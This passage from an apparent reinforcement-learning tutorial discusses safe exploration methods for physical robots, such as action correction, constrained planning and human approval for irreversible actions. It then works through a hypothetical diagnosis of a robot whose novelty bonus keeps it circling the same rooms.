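Results can also conflict between benchmarks. Separate value heads for the two rewards clearly helped in the one maze Yuan and colleagues used, but a single head did slightly better in Burda and colleagues' earlier test on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A builder should first reproduce a published result, then test on at least one environment that resembles the intended use. None of these benchmarks can test how an agent behaves when damage is permanent, because a reset undoes whatever the agent did.

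### Safety during exploration

A physical robot should go through these tests in simulation first, although a simulator contains only the hazards its designers thought of. Laskin and colleagues warn that more capable robots trained without a task reward could harm themselves or their surroundings.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy used during learning to be safe, including the early ones. An emergency stop has to begin while the agent can still stop safely, and just before an unsafe state may be too late. For example, a cart moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so it will go over a ledge if it starts braking one metre away.

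One way to guarantee this is to correct each action before the robot carries it out. ATACOM, the framework behind *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), converts the policy's proposed action into one that satisfies the constraints. For example, a simple constraint could limit the cart's speed towards the ledge, in metres per second, to half its distance from the ledge in metres. The cart could then approach at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. ATACOM needs mathematical descriptions of the robot's dynamics and of every constraint, so it can't protect against a hazard nobody has described.

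When the dynamics are unknown, an agent can explore by planning optimistically about what it doesn't know but pessimistically about whether an action will break a constraint, as in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) further limits exploration to where better knowledge is essential for the task. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a safety policy trained beforehand takes over from the exploring policy when its value estimates indicate danger.

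Penalizing violations is simpler but less reliable. Mani, Mai and colleagues note in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) that heavy early penalties can make an agent avoid risky regions that also contain high rewards. Their method instead learns how safe each state is and gives the policy that information.

A builder can also block irreversible actions, ration them or require a person's approval for them. Delaying them isn't enough, because an agent seeking information may still pull a dangerous lever after trying everything else. Before training, the builder should also decide what will end a run, such as any constraint violation, a sensor reading outside the range covered in simulation, or a safety policy intervening more often than it did in simulation.

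As and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance on difficult exploration tasks while maintaining safety during learning, and they prove a safety guarantee under regularity assumptions about the dynamics and constraints. Mani and colleagues report better task performance with fewer violations during training. MICE, the method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026), adds an intrinsic cost that discourages the agent from approaching hazards. In the simulated tasks of Safety Gym, it significantly reduced violations and performed the tasks as well as or better than other methods. However, the constraint in these tasks only requires the total cost to stay below a threshold, which can still allow some violations.

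By the $3/N$ rule given earlier for random policies, an agent that completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, or about 30 violations in 10,000 episodes. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such episodes, which is rarely practical on a physical robot.

### A worked diagnosis

A hypothetical maintenance robot has to find a leaking valve in a simulated plant with 40 rooms. The valve is equally likely to be in any room, and the robot receives an RND bonus as well as the task reward. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

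Between 10 and 50 million training steps, the robot's intrinsic return per episode rises from 30 to 55, while its success rate stays at about 20%. The builder trains the controls, with 20 runs of each agent:

| Agent | Success rate | Rooms ever visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 12% | 9 |
| Bonus only | 10% | 26 |
| Task reward and replayed bonus | 11% | 10 |
| Task reward and real bonus | 20% | 26 |

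The success rate has a standard deviation of 6 points across runs, so 20 runs are enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The real bonus helps the robot explore, while a random reward of the same size does not. But the robot hasn't entered a new room since step 10 million.

The builder first checks whether noise attracts the robot by putting a flickering monitor in one room. The robot spends 3% of its steps in that room, and the same share when the monitor shows a still picture, so this kind of noise doesn't attract it.

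Rescoring old images gives a clearer result. The bonus for images of the east wing falls to 10% of its original value while the robot is in that wing, then climbs back to 70% while the robot is in the west wing. Using the original normalization statistics gives nearly the same figures, so the likely cause is forgetting. Recordings show the robot walking a circuit of the same 26 rooms. Its intrinsic return has been rising because it completes the circuit faster.

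The builder then removes the bonus and trains for another 5 million steps. Success rises to 34%, as the robot begins to inspect valves along its route. The bonus was therefore distracting it from the task. But the robot still doesn't visit the other 14 rooms, so it can find at most 65% of the leaks.

These results are consistent with forgetting but don't prove that it caused the circuit. To test this, the builder restores the bonus and changes only the predictor's training, mixing old images with new ones. In 20 new runs, the bonus for old images stays below 15% of its original value and the intrinsic return falls to 8. The robot reaches 38 rooms and finds 61% of the leaks. If success had stayed at 20%, the predictor would still have forgotten old images in the earlier runs, but the builder would have had to look for another cause, starting with the bonus weight.
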